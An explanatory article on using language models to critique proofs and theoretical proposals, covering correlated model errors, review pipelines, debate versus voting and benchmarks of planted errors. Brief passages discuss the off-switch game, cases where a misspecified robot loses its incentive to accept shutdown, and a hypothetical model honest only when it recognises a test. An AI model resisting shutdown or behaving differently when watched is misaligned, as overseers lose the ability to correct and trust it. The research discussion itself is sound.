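# Language models as adversarial reviewers of theoretical proposals, and how far their critiques count as independent checks

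## What it means to have a model attack a theory

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such programs. In an adversarial review, a person gives a model a piece of reasoning, such as a proof, a philosophical argument or a framework for thinking about a risk, and tells it to look for flaws. The model returns a list of objections within minutes, and someone then has to decide which of them hold.

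The practice resembles the older roles of journal referee and devil's advocate, but an author can now get ten reviews almost as easily as one, from models made by several companies. The author may be tempted to count ten favourable verdicts as ten pieces of evidence. Whether they deserve that weight depends partly on how good the models are at finding faults, and partly on whether the tenth verdict could still have been unfavourable given the first nine.

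### Theoretical proposals

A theoretical proposal is a framework, definition, proof or argument whose value depends more on its reasoning than on new data. The clearest cases come from mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. When no colour was left for a country, Kempe swapped two colours along a chain of countries to free one. For a country with five neighbours, he sometimes made two such swaps together. Each swap is valid by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the proof was invalid by drawing a map on which making both swaps gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

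Philosophical proposals are often definitions. One traditional account defines knowledge as true belief held with good reason. Edmund Gettier challenged this definition in a three-page paper in 1963. In one case, a job applicant named Smith has strong evidence that a rival will get the job and that the rival has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. Smith then gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he had good reason for it, but few readers want to call it knowledge.

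AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, has many proposals of this kind because much of it deals with machines that nobody has built yet. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action but does not know *u*, the action's value to the human. If it acts at once, the expected value is the average of *u*. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it waits, and the human knows *u* and decides sensibly, the action goes ahead only when *u* is positive, so the expected value is the average of max(*u*, 0). This is never lower than the other two values, so a robot that is unsure about *u* has a reason to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

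The argument is valid but depends heavily on its assumptions. A robot that is fairly sure of *u* does better by not asking a human who often decides badly. Ryan Carey later constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake in specifying the robot's possible goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Faults like these are harder to expose than the faults of an experiment. When a laboratory reports a surprising measurement, a second laboratory can repeat the procedure, and the result doesn't depend on whether the second team found the first paper persuasive. A theory has no procedure to repeat, so the checker has to go through the reasoning again, and a step that looked natural to its author will often look natural to the next reader too. That is roughly what happened to Kempe's proof for eleven years. Testing his theorem on maps would not have exposed the error in the proof,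 because four colours really are enough, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Outside mathematics, the two sides may also disagree about what would count as a failure. A defender of the old definition of knowledge can add a condition to exclude Smith's case, or insist that Smith did know. Someone who proposes a framework can reply to almost any objection by narrowing a term.

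### The review and its three roles

Structural review examines how a proposal's definitions, assumptions, inferences and conclusions depend on one another. It is narrower than journal refereeing, which also involves judging whether the work is new and important, and it is separate from checking facts or prose. Heawood's map challenged an inference, Gettier's applicant a definition, and Carey's cases an assumption. A structural reviewer also checks whether a conclusion is broader than the argument supports. For example, the off-switch result concerns one robot, one human and one decision, so an author who used it to conclude that advanced AI will in general accept correction would be claiming far too much.

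Any such review has three roles. The proposer is the person or model that wrote the proposal. The critic is a model instructed to find faults in it. The adjudicator is the person or model that decides which of the critic's objections hold.

The adjudicator's job is easy to overlook and often the hardest. A model told to find faults will usually produce some, however good the text is, and an objection to something sound is a false alarm. Sorting real objections from false alarms takes much the same knowledge as finding them. An author who pastes a draft into a chatbot and judges the replies is both proposer and adjudicator, and has an interest in the outcome. A single model can also fill every role, with one run drafting a framework, a second attacking it, and a third ruling on the objections, in which case nothing outside the model has examined the argument.

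### Why people turn to models now

Part of the reason is the number of papers. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before any journal has reviewed them), received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) gave these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced a limit of two new papers per author per month from October 1, 2026. Boboris explained that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and arXiv's volunteer moderators could spot the few people far above it. The new cap is a stopgap while arXiv works out how to replace that limit. It has not yet reduced submissions, which reached another record of 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

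These totals cover every kind of paper, so they don't show how much new theory there is or how much of it a model wrote. But there is reason to expect theory to grow at least as fast as the rest, because a framework or an argument needs only text, which language models produce most easily, while an experiment still needs equipment, subjects or computing time. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, seem to have anticipated this problem for their position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, they required human authors to substantially write the final text and limited AI to copy-editing and similar peripheral changes, though authors could use AI in the research behind the papers.

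The number of expert readers has not grown as fast. ICLR (2026), another large machine-learning conference, needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers to decide on 13,763 papers, or about four reviews per person. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major conference in the field. Some reviewers already use a model for part of the work, with or without permission. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference's organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. NeurIPS is running an experiment in its main programme that gives reviewers approved model support.

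Some authors, such as a retired engineer with a theory of consciousness or a student with a new argument about AI risk, may know nobody who could find the flaws in their work, and specialists rarely answer unsolicited letters about such work. If a model doesn't critique it, realistically no one will. These authors are also the least able to judge whether the model's critique is right.

### Competence and independence

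A critic is competent to the extent that it finds a proposal's faults and does not object to the sound parts. Researchers can measure competence by giving the critic texts whose faults they already know. A check is independent if its errors are unrelated to those of the proposer and the other checks, once we account for whether the proposal is sound. Testing one critic alone cannot measure independence, because independence is a relation between checks.

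The words "given whether the proposal is sound" are essential. Suppose two thermometers in the same room both read 20 degrees. They may agree simply because the room is at 20 degrees and both work. But if both have sensors from the same faulty batch, which reads three degrees too high, they will also agree on 20 in a room at 17 degrees. The second thermometer guards against the first having been dropped or misread, but not against the bad batch, and twenty more from the same box wouldn't help. The two readings alone are not enough to tell the good pair from the bad pair. To do that, one has to put the thermometers somewhere with a known temperature, such as melting ice, and check whether they are wrong together.

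Critics work the same way. Suppose two of them each judge nine proposals in ten correctly, whether the proposals are sound or not, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81 proposals out of 100 and both wrong on one, so they give the same verdict 82 times. An observer who expected independent reviewers to agree about half the time, like two coins, would wrongly suspect copying. In symbols, critics A and B are independent when

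P(A objects and B objects | sound) = P(A objects | sound) × P(B objects | sound),

and when the same equation holds for unsound proposals. Even this needs some care in use, since a very subtle flaw will defeat most readers, and two reviewers with nothing else in common will miss some of the same ones. What counts against independence is shared error beyond what chance and the difficulty of the material explain.

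In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong. With three wrong options to choose from, random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, but the average pair matched about 60% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the questions themselves, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Choosing an option is also a different task from criticising a theory. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a different model automatically provides a second opinion.

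A critic can be competent without being independent, or independent without being very competent. An excellent critic adds little if it has exactly the same blind spots as an equally good one the author has already consulted, while a mediocre critic with unrelated blind spots may catch the one fault that everyone else missed. The critic's blind spots should also be compared with the proposer's. If a model helped write the theory and an assumption entered the draft unnoticed, the same model or a closely related one may miss it again in review.

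### Why models from different companies may share habits

This can happen at several stages of the usual process for making a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first train a model on a very large number of examples from across the internet, from which it learns general patterns of language and knowledge. They then refine it by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind of answer that raters prefer. On tasks such as mathematics and programming, training can reward answers that a program has confirmed to be correct. Developers also increasingly use synthetic data (artificially generated examples) and distillation, in which one model learns by imitating the output of a stronger one.

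Companies keep their training methods secret, but their training data plainly overlaps because they draw on the same public internet. Raters at different firms may well reward the same tone and the same signs of thoroughness. Some models are also trained on the output of another company's models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk conceded in court in the spring of 2026 that the AI company xAI had done this to some extent with OpenAI's models. An author who chose one reviewer from each company would have had no reason to suspect the connection.

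How much each of these causes contributes is uncertain. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 events, and found that they tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar tuning on human feedback and similar internal design as explanations, but did not test them against one another, and the models (GPT-4o and its contemporaries) are now old. Kim and colleagues, who compared 349 models, found that pairs from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more wrong answers than other pairs did. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design, so common ownership explains only part of the overlap.

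Models can show habits in what they write as well as in what they get wrong. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. They could not establish why, but mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible causes. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, which confirms that the answers are concentrated. But they found a long tail of other images instead of a second group, and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also showed that two answers to the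 same prompt can score as highly similar while expressing different ideas, which inflates the original measure. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so it is still unclear how much more often the models use rivers than the human writers they learned from.

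## How an adversarial review is put together

Before a critic can usefully attack a proposal, someone has to identify its claims and work out which ones support the others. Otherwise the critic may attack a sentence that the author could delete without weakening the proposal.

Suppose a company writes a test of 500 factual questions that its language model can demonstrably answer correctly. The company defines a model as honest if it gives no false answers on the test. It then reports that its own model passed, assumes that the test resembles real use, and concludes that the model is honest in real use.

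### Claims, dependencies and targets

The reviewer starts by restating the proposal as numbered claims. The invented framework has five:

1. A model is honest if it passes the test (definition).
2. This model passed the test (result).
3. This model is honest (from 1 and 2).
4. The test resembles real use (assumption).
5. This model is honest in real use (from 3 and 4).

Restating the claims sometimes exposes a problem by itself, because a paragraph that seemed to argue for a conclusion may turn out only to state it. The author should confirm the list of claims, since a critic that misreads one will attack something nobody proposed. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a separate model run extracts a paper's core claims, method and reported evidence before other runs start to question them.

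Next the reviewer draws which claim depends on which:

```
1 definition  ----+
                  +---> 3 honest ---+
2 test result ----+                 +---> 5 honest in real use
4 test resembles real use ----------+
```

If claim 1 or claim 2 fails, claims 3 and 5 lose their support. If claim 4 fails, only claim 5 loses its support. Each conclusion here needs both of the claims that support it. In other proposals, a conclusion rests on two separate arguments and still has support if one of them fails, so the graph should show whether a conclusion needs both supports or only one.

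The graph helps the reviewer choose targets, but counting the claims that depend on each one is not quite enough. As many claims depend on claim 2 as on claim 1, yet anyone with the test records can settle claim 2 in a few minutes. Claim 4 supports only one other claim, but the company wants to advertise that one. A sensible critic would start with claims 1 and 4.

### Kinds of attack

A counterexample is a case that meets a claim's conditions but violates its conclusion. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report one that a Google model found when they asked it to pick an open question from a paper and solve it. In that paper, Korula and colleagues studied items that arrive one at a time in random order, each going to whichever recipient gains most from it. They proved that this rule achieves at least 0.5052 of the best possible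 total value. They also conjectured that, on average, adding a copy of an item at the end of the sequence gains no more than moving the item itself there. The model's counterexample refuted this conjecture, which would have raised the guarantee to 0.567 if true.

The model constructed a case with three items and two recipients. The total gain, averaged over the six possible orders, was about 20.43 for the copies and 20.30 for the moved items. The researchers checked the arithmetic, and the case disproves the conjecture. The argument for 0.567 therefore fails, but 0.5052 stands because its proof did not need the conjecture.

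A critic can also look for a hidden premise, something the argument needs but never states. Euclid's first proposition builds an equilateral triangle from the point where two circles cross, but none of Euclid's axioms guarantees that the circles cross. A related fault is circularity, where the argument assumes its own conclusion. This can be hard to spot when the assumption and the conclusion are worded differently. In 1663 John Wallis derived Euclid's parallel postulate from the assumption that triangles of the same shape exist in every size, which is equivalent to the postulate.

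Sometimes a word changes its meaning between premise and conclusion. John Stuart Mill argued that the proof that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the proof that something is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worthy of desire. An argument can also reach a conclusion broader than its premises support, as when someone applies the off-switch result to advanced AI in general.

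Untestability is a fault only in claims about the world, since definitions and proofs don't predict anything. Karl Popper complained that no behaviour could count against Alfred Adler's psychology, because it could attribute both drowning a child and dying to save one to feelings of inferiority. Finally, a proposal may conflict with a known result. A method meant to shorten every computer file without losing information must fail, because there are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones.

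These attacks differ in how easily a second person can confirm them. Checking a counterexample or a conflict with a theorem may take only arithmetic, but deciding whether a word's meaning has shifted usually takes an argument about what the author meant.

### Writing and checking an objection

A vague objection costs the adjudicator a lot of time, so a good procedure makes the critic name the target, the fault, the evidence and the consequence. Here are three objections to the invented framework:

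| | Target | Fault | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step from 3 to 5 | "Honest" changes meaning | A model that tells the truth only when it recognises a test would satisfy claim 1 | Claim 5 does not follow if "honest" has its ordinary meaning |
| B | Claim 4 | Hidden premise that users' wishes make no difference | Nobody in the test hopes for a particular answer, but customers often do | Claim 5 has no support for conversations where the user wants to hear something |
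| C | Claim 3 | Circularity | The company defines honesty by the test, then uses the test to show honesty | Claims 3 and 5 fall |

Objections A and B are sound. Objection C is mistaken, though tempting. The company can define a word by a test and then run the test, and the model could have failed it. Claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2. The definition is flawed because it doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by honesty, but objection A already covers that.

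Part of the checking can be mechanical. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a system in which a program compares every quotation with its source. A separate model then judges what the quotation establishes, without seeing which side it was meant to support. They hid the side because earlier research had shown that a judging model shifts its score towards one it has already seen. A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the source, so Objection C would pass this check because its quotations are accurate.

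The adjudicator then rejects each objection, accepts it, or accepts it with a smaller consequence, and the author revises. The company might rename its property "passes the factual test" and limit claim 5 to conversations in which the user has no preferred answer. These revisions change claim 1, so the reviewer has to follow the arrows again and recheck claims 3 and 5. The reviewer should also watch for a framework that survives only because its author keeps repairing the definitions.

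It helps to give the revised version to a critic that has not seen the earlier ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of language models for open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier exchanges accepted intermediate versions of the proof seven times. A fresh critic rejected all of them, and human referees later judged the solution incomplete. The method is not reliable, though. On another problem, a critic accepted a solution that rested on an unsupported technical assertion, and on a third, the critic rejected every version of a solution that referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

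### The flaw in "SNARGs for NP from LWE"

Woodruff and colleagues also document a model finding a fatal error in a new cryptography paper on succinct non-interactive arguments, or SNARGs. A SNARG is a very short proof that a statement about a computation is true. With one, a phone could send a large calculation to a remote server and check the proof of the result instead of repeating the work.

In December 2025 Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted "SNARGs for NP from LWE". They claimed to construct SNARGs for all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, assuming only that a well-studied problem called learning with errors (LWE) is very hard. This would have been a breakthrough, because earlier constructions relied on idealised hash functions or on much stronger assumptions.

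Woodruff and colleagues gave the preprint to an internal Google model. They did not simply ask it to check the proof, because such prompts often lead to superficial reviews or invented errors when the mathematics is complex. Their prompt had five steps:

1. Write an initial review that is strictly objective and only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticise that review by verifying every derivation, looking for invented content and making sure that each alleged error is substantive.
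3. Write a revised review.
4. Criticise the revised review as well, refining its logic and making sure it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

Further instructions on rigour allowed the model to call something a complete proof only if it had verified every step. Otherwise it had to use the label "Structured Partial Progress" and tag each gap or unproven assumption.

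The final review identified a mismatch between a definition and the construction that was supposed to satisfy it. Guan and Yogev's method starts from a long proof, of which the verifier reads only a few places, and computes a short digest that they call its shadow. The computation also uses a random value γ. Write *F*(Π, γ) for the shadow of a proof Π. The definition required that whenever two proofs Π and Π′ agree at the places the verifier reads,

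*F*(Π, γ) = *F*(Π′, γ) for every γ.

The construction ensured only that the two shadows match with high probability when γ is random. If they differ for one value of γ in a billion, the construction still meets this guarantee but does not satisfy the definition. This matters because the security proof used the stronger property, treating the shadow as fixed once someone has committed to a proof. An attacker who found a γ for which the shadows differ could break the link between the committed proof and its shadow, and forge a convincing argument for a false statement.

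Woodruff and colleagues then asked two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, to examine the paper and the critique. Jain and Jin confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem. They also noted that the model had produced some "noise" by flagging less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev agreed that the error was real, added a note in red to their paper, and later became co-authors of Google's account.

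According to Mohnblatt's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (2026), Guan announced the bug a few days after announcing the result and said that the authors did not know how to fix it. They eventually withdrew the claim to have built SNARGs for NP from LWE and kept other parts of the work. An early revision of Guan and Yogev's *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model* computes the shadow without any randomness, so there is no bad γ to find. But it now also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful and very complex way of scrambling programs. Guan and Yogev point out that other researchers had already built SNARGs from that assumption.

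*Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) has since gone through further revisions, the latest in September 2026. Its result now depends on LWE and a special kind of commitment scheme, which Guan and Yogev can build only from strong assumptions. The paper still contributes to the older question of whether a famous SNARG design by Silvio Micali can be secure with a real hash function in place of an idealised one.

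The case shows that a model can find a subtle structural fault in a specialist paper, but not how often that happens. Successes are also more likely than failures to become case studies. Mohnblatt asks how the technique would do on a large sample of papers and what its false-positive rate would be, and notes that neither the model nor the full text about rigour is public. It is also unclear whether the noise included objections that were wrong.

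Woodruff and colleagues do not compare the two rounds of self-criticism with a plain prompt on the same paper, so it is also unclear whether those rounds made the difference. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because Pavlíček and colleagues, surveying earlier experiments, report that models tend to make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback. The exception is tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, and comparing an alleged gap with the text may sometimes be such a task.

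### How hostile the critic should be

A hostile prompt tells the critic to refute the proposal, a balanced one asks which parts hold up and which fail, and a collaborative one asks for help making the argument work. This choice can determine the verdict. *Gen-Review* (2025) used GPT-4o, an older model, to review papers submitted to ICLR. A neutral prompt produced strongly positive reviews, and changing one word was enough to make the reviews favour either acceptance or rejection. An author who tells a critic to be harsh therefore learns little from a harsh verdict, although the specific objections may still be right.

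Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) tested hostile critics on technical documents in *TriAdReview*. One model wrote a document, a second reviewed it as a "devil's advocate" and a third as a "proposal destroyer". If the writer rejected a suggestion, a model other than the reviewer that made it judged the dispute. The judges sided with the writer in 58.0% of 212 disputes, found a compromise in 26.9% and sided with the reviewer in 15.1%. These figures do not give a false-alarm rate, because they exclude every suggestion the writer accepted, and because the judges may have been wrong.

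The reviewed documents scored 10.1% higher on average, but the model that scored them had also written them. A second scorer, which had served as a reviewer, gave a gain of 2.7%, too small to rule out chance. Security audits improved most on the main scorer's marks, by 27.6%. Requirements analyses, which have to cover everything a system must do, got 7.5% worse because the writer model cut necessary parts in response to the critiques. The loss was smaller, but still present, when one reviewer was told to look for missing requirements instead.

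The same can happen to a theory. If a proof lacks a step, the author can supply the step or give up the theorem, and a critic rewarded for refuting theories will tend to recommend giving it up. Euiwoong Lee, one of Woodruff's co-authors, worked more collaboratively when the roles were reversed and he was reviewing a model's proof. He could not fully verify the first version, so he repeatedly asked for the reference behind each non-trivial step, looked it up and gave it back to the model. The model eventually produced a self-contained proof that he could follow. None of these researchers gave the same critic the same theory under all three kinds of instruction, so the best choice is still largely guesswork. A reasonable compromise is to set a high standard for evidence but leave the critic free to report that it found no fault.

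### One critic or several

A single critic tends to concentrate on the most obvious problems. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system meant to counter this with five separate critics, which look for problems of scope, method, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each critic must support its claim with a quotation. An advocate answers for the authors, and the critic must then revise or withdraw the claim. A moderator decides whether to pursue a more specific version of the claim, and a final review considers the surviving claims from all five perspectives.

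The researchers tested the system on 414 papers with 1,905 known limitations that their authors had not acknowledged. Its precision, the share of reported limitations that a model judged correct, was 40.3%, compared with 22.5% for a single critic told to reason step by step. Its ten highest-ranked objections covered 36.1% of the known limitations, compared with 32.6% for the single critic. So the additional steps mainly removed bad objections and found only slightly more good ones. The system's five critics, each with an opponent and a moderator, also use many more model calls than a single critic, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

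Goyal and colleagues divide the work differently, with separate agents for claims, literature, missing comparisons and sceptical questions. They used a model judge to compare this system's reviews with those of a single agent that had the same underlying model and search tool. The judge chose the divided system overall in 70.0% of cases and the single agent in 29.1%. On technical accuracy, the closest of their measures to structural review, the two were almost even, at 37.2% and 36.0%, with the rest ties.

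Giving critics different personalities seems less promising than giving them different jobs. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) assigned personas, such as a Zen master speaking in koans, to small models debating factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy fell, and teams with three nearly identical personas did worst. This is compatible with the *Tree-of-Concerns* result, because a persona changes how a model talks, while the *Tree-of-Concerns* critics receive different things to inspect.

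### Debate compared with voting

Several models can also debate one another. In the most common form of debate, they answer a question separately, read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. A simpler alternative is to skip the discussion and take a vote on the independent answers. A fair comparison has to give both methods roughly equal compute, because asking a question more times tends to improve the result.

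*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting among five answers with debate that used five answers in every round, so voting had no advantage in the number of answers. On seven benchmarks with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time on average, the best form of debate 73.8%, and voting 76.9%. Voting's lead over debate came entirely from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. With Llama3.1-8B, voting led debate by 72.4% to 69.9%, and that lead did not depend on the arithmetic test.

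Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that each model picks an answer with a probability equal to its belief in that answer, and then shifts its belief towards whatever the others picked. An urn with six white balls and four black ones behaves similarly. Draw a ball, put it back and add another of the same colour. The expected share of white balls is now

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

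exactly as before. A particular urn will drift towards one colour, but the average over many urns stays put. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If debate works this way, talking does not raise the models' average belief in the right answer. But the models in this theory only count answers, and an objection is supposed to work through its reasons. Choi and colleagues could themselves improve debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

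Ferreira and colleagues compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, so both methods used the same number of answers. Across 23 open models and four tasks, debate averaged 84.4% and voting 84.8%, against 80.4% for a single answer. Debate processed 3.4 times as much text because the agents repeatedly reread one another's answers, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Voting also scored slightly higher when teams mixed models. Eighty teams of three different models averaged 88.4% when they debated and 89.4% when the same models voted. The researchers also found that long transcripts had overflowed the models' input limits, and fixing this removed an apparent deficit of 1.8 points for debate. Other experiments may have missed the same problem.

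Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that small identical models often switched to the majority's answer, in the worst case 85.5% of the time. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as letting each model correct itself alone, with equal or lower accuracy. But in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), another comparison under a matched budget, debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

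Pavlíček and colleagues tested a more court-like arrangement on 300 factual claims. An advocate and a challenger presented quoted evidence, an auditor assessed it, and a program derived the verdict. With one small model in every role, this tribunal got 164 claims right, while five votes by the same model got 196 at a similar cost. The tribunal scored lower mainly because it declined to decide on 132 claims. When the researchers used a single judge's verdict for the claims it left undecided, the total was 195, practically the same as voting. Using a larger auditor or one from another company did not make the tribunal's decisions more reliable.

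The evidence for debate before a judge is stronger when the critic knows more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then addressed a weaker judge. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. Under the main prompts, the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable improvement in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

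The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge checked its objections instead of accepting them on trust. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. One independent critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. The main comparison was with a proposer that had no critic, so it does not show that a critic does better than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

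A program can compare and count the answers in all these tests, but it can't do the same with objections to a theory. The nearest equivalent of voting is to run several critics separately and have the adjudicator examine every objection they raise. An author who has nine model runs available would probably do better to use them for separate critiques and for checking the results than for a long argument between three models.

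## Whether models find real errors in proofs and technical papers

To learn how often models find flaws like the one in the SNARG paper, researchers need many papers and a way to know what is wrong with each. They can plant errors themselves, collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake, or ask authors what a model found in their papers.

Planting errors in papers is the clearest way to test reviews, because the tester knows which errors a review should mention. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, for instance by flipping the sign of a term or making an abstract contradict the body of the paper. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and the models' scores depend partly on how the tester plants them. When Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, first planted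 errors in psychology papers, the models found them so easily that the test was useless, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as altering it.

Withdrawn papers contain real mistakes, but the withdrawal notices often describe them vaguely. In one example from *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the notice mentions only "a flaw in Lemma 9". A model's review had questioned the proof of Lemma 9, particularly its intricate algorithm, but the model grading the review did not count this as an exact match. The researchers added a looser grading rule for such cases. Withdrawn papers are also a biased sample, because they contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

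*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of papers containing errors that their authors or a retraction notice had confirmed. The researchers warn that these papers may also contain unrecorded errors. A grader may also credit a model for naming the right theorem even when the model's objection is irrelevant.

Authors' own reports cover new work that nobody has corrected yet, but they include only the errors that authors accept and don't show what the critic missed.

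### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real errors that a critic finds. Precision is the share of its objections that are correct. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items to which it objects. Suppose three critics each review 100 proposals, of which 20 have a serious flaw and 80 are sound:

| Critic | Flawed proposals it objects to | Sound proposals it objects to | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
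|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Selective | 12 | 8 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Objects to nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The first critic catches every flaw because it objects to every proposal, so its objections don't help identify the flawed ones. A proposal has a one in five chance of being flawed both before and after this critic objects. An objection from the selective critic raises that chance to three in five, although this critic misses eight flaws that the first one flagged.

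*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of articles in six of the journals. A manual check of 30 articles found two plausible cases of error, but both were too complex to be sure about.

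Making reviewers choose between two versions of the same work removes the reward for indiscriminate objections. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human validators see two versions of an experiment side by side, one with a planted flaw, and pick the sounder one. If a model took the same test, objecting to both versions would not improve its score, and random guessing would be right half the time.

The term "false-positive rate" has more than one meaning in published work. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of a critic's objections that are clearly false, which is roughly one minus precision. Most of the systems they tested scored below 10%. But a critic could score 10% and still raise a false alarm on every sound paper, if it made ten comments on each, nine right and one wrong.

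Precision is hard to measure because published papers are rarely free of errors. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a Stanford-led study in which an AI tool found an average of 5.9 objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas or calculations, per NeurIPS paper from 2025. A critic that misses a planted error may therefore have found one that was already in the paper. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but nobody has checked how many of its other comments were right.

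### Errors that break a paper's main claims

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated the planting of errors so that they could test models on hundreds of papers. They started with 623 papers from ICML 2025. GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's central claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held while the text stayed coherent.

Xi and colleagues filtered these errors in two steps. First, a fresh run of the same model removed those it classified as invalid or too easy. Another run then searched the altered paper, and they discarded every error it found. This left 468 of GPT 5's 9,154 errors and 1,287 of Gemini's 4,025. Taking one error per paper in each set gave 713 test cases. People checked a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 valid.

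A change in one passage can make another passage wrong. For example, changing what an algorithm is supposed to do may make its stated running time incorrect. Xi and colleagues therefore had a model mark every passage the error affected, and counted a hit if the tested model pointed to any of them. Each tested model could return up to ten short excerpts, most serious first.

GPT 5 did best. When it could list up to ten excerpts, they included the planted error in 39.1% of cases. Its first three included the error in 19.2% of cases, and its first in 9.0%. With the same limit of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%. Part of the difference may come from list length, since GPT 5 typically returned nine excerpts and Gemini 2.5 Pro four.

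The filtering removes errors that a strong model had already found, so all these figures are low by design, and 39.1% does not measure GPT 5's recall on ordinary mistakes. The fall from 39.1% to 9.0% is more informative because it shows that GPT 5 often found the error but did not rank it as the most serious problem.

Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, found a similar difficulty with ICLR submissions. A pool of 256 candidate concerns covered 79.3% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, weighted by seriousness. A perfect selector could have kept all of that coverage in a list of 32, but selectors that saw only the paper retained 40–44%. An author who asks for a short list therefore currently loses much of the coverage.

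### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) aims to find more of the real errors in a paper without giving its author too many objections to check. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, explain why running a model many times is a poor solution. Suppose each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. After ten runs, the author has about 100 items to check, and on average one of them is the critical error. Even if the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of them includes it. Several runs may also concentrate on the same pages and neglect the rest.

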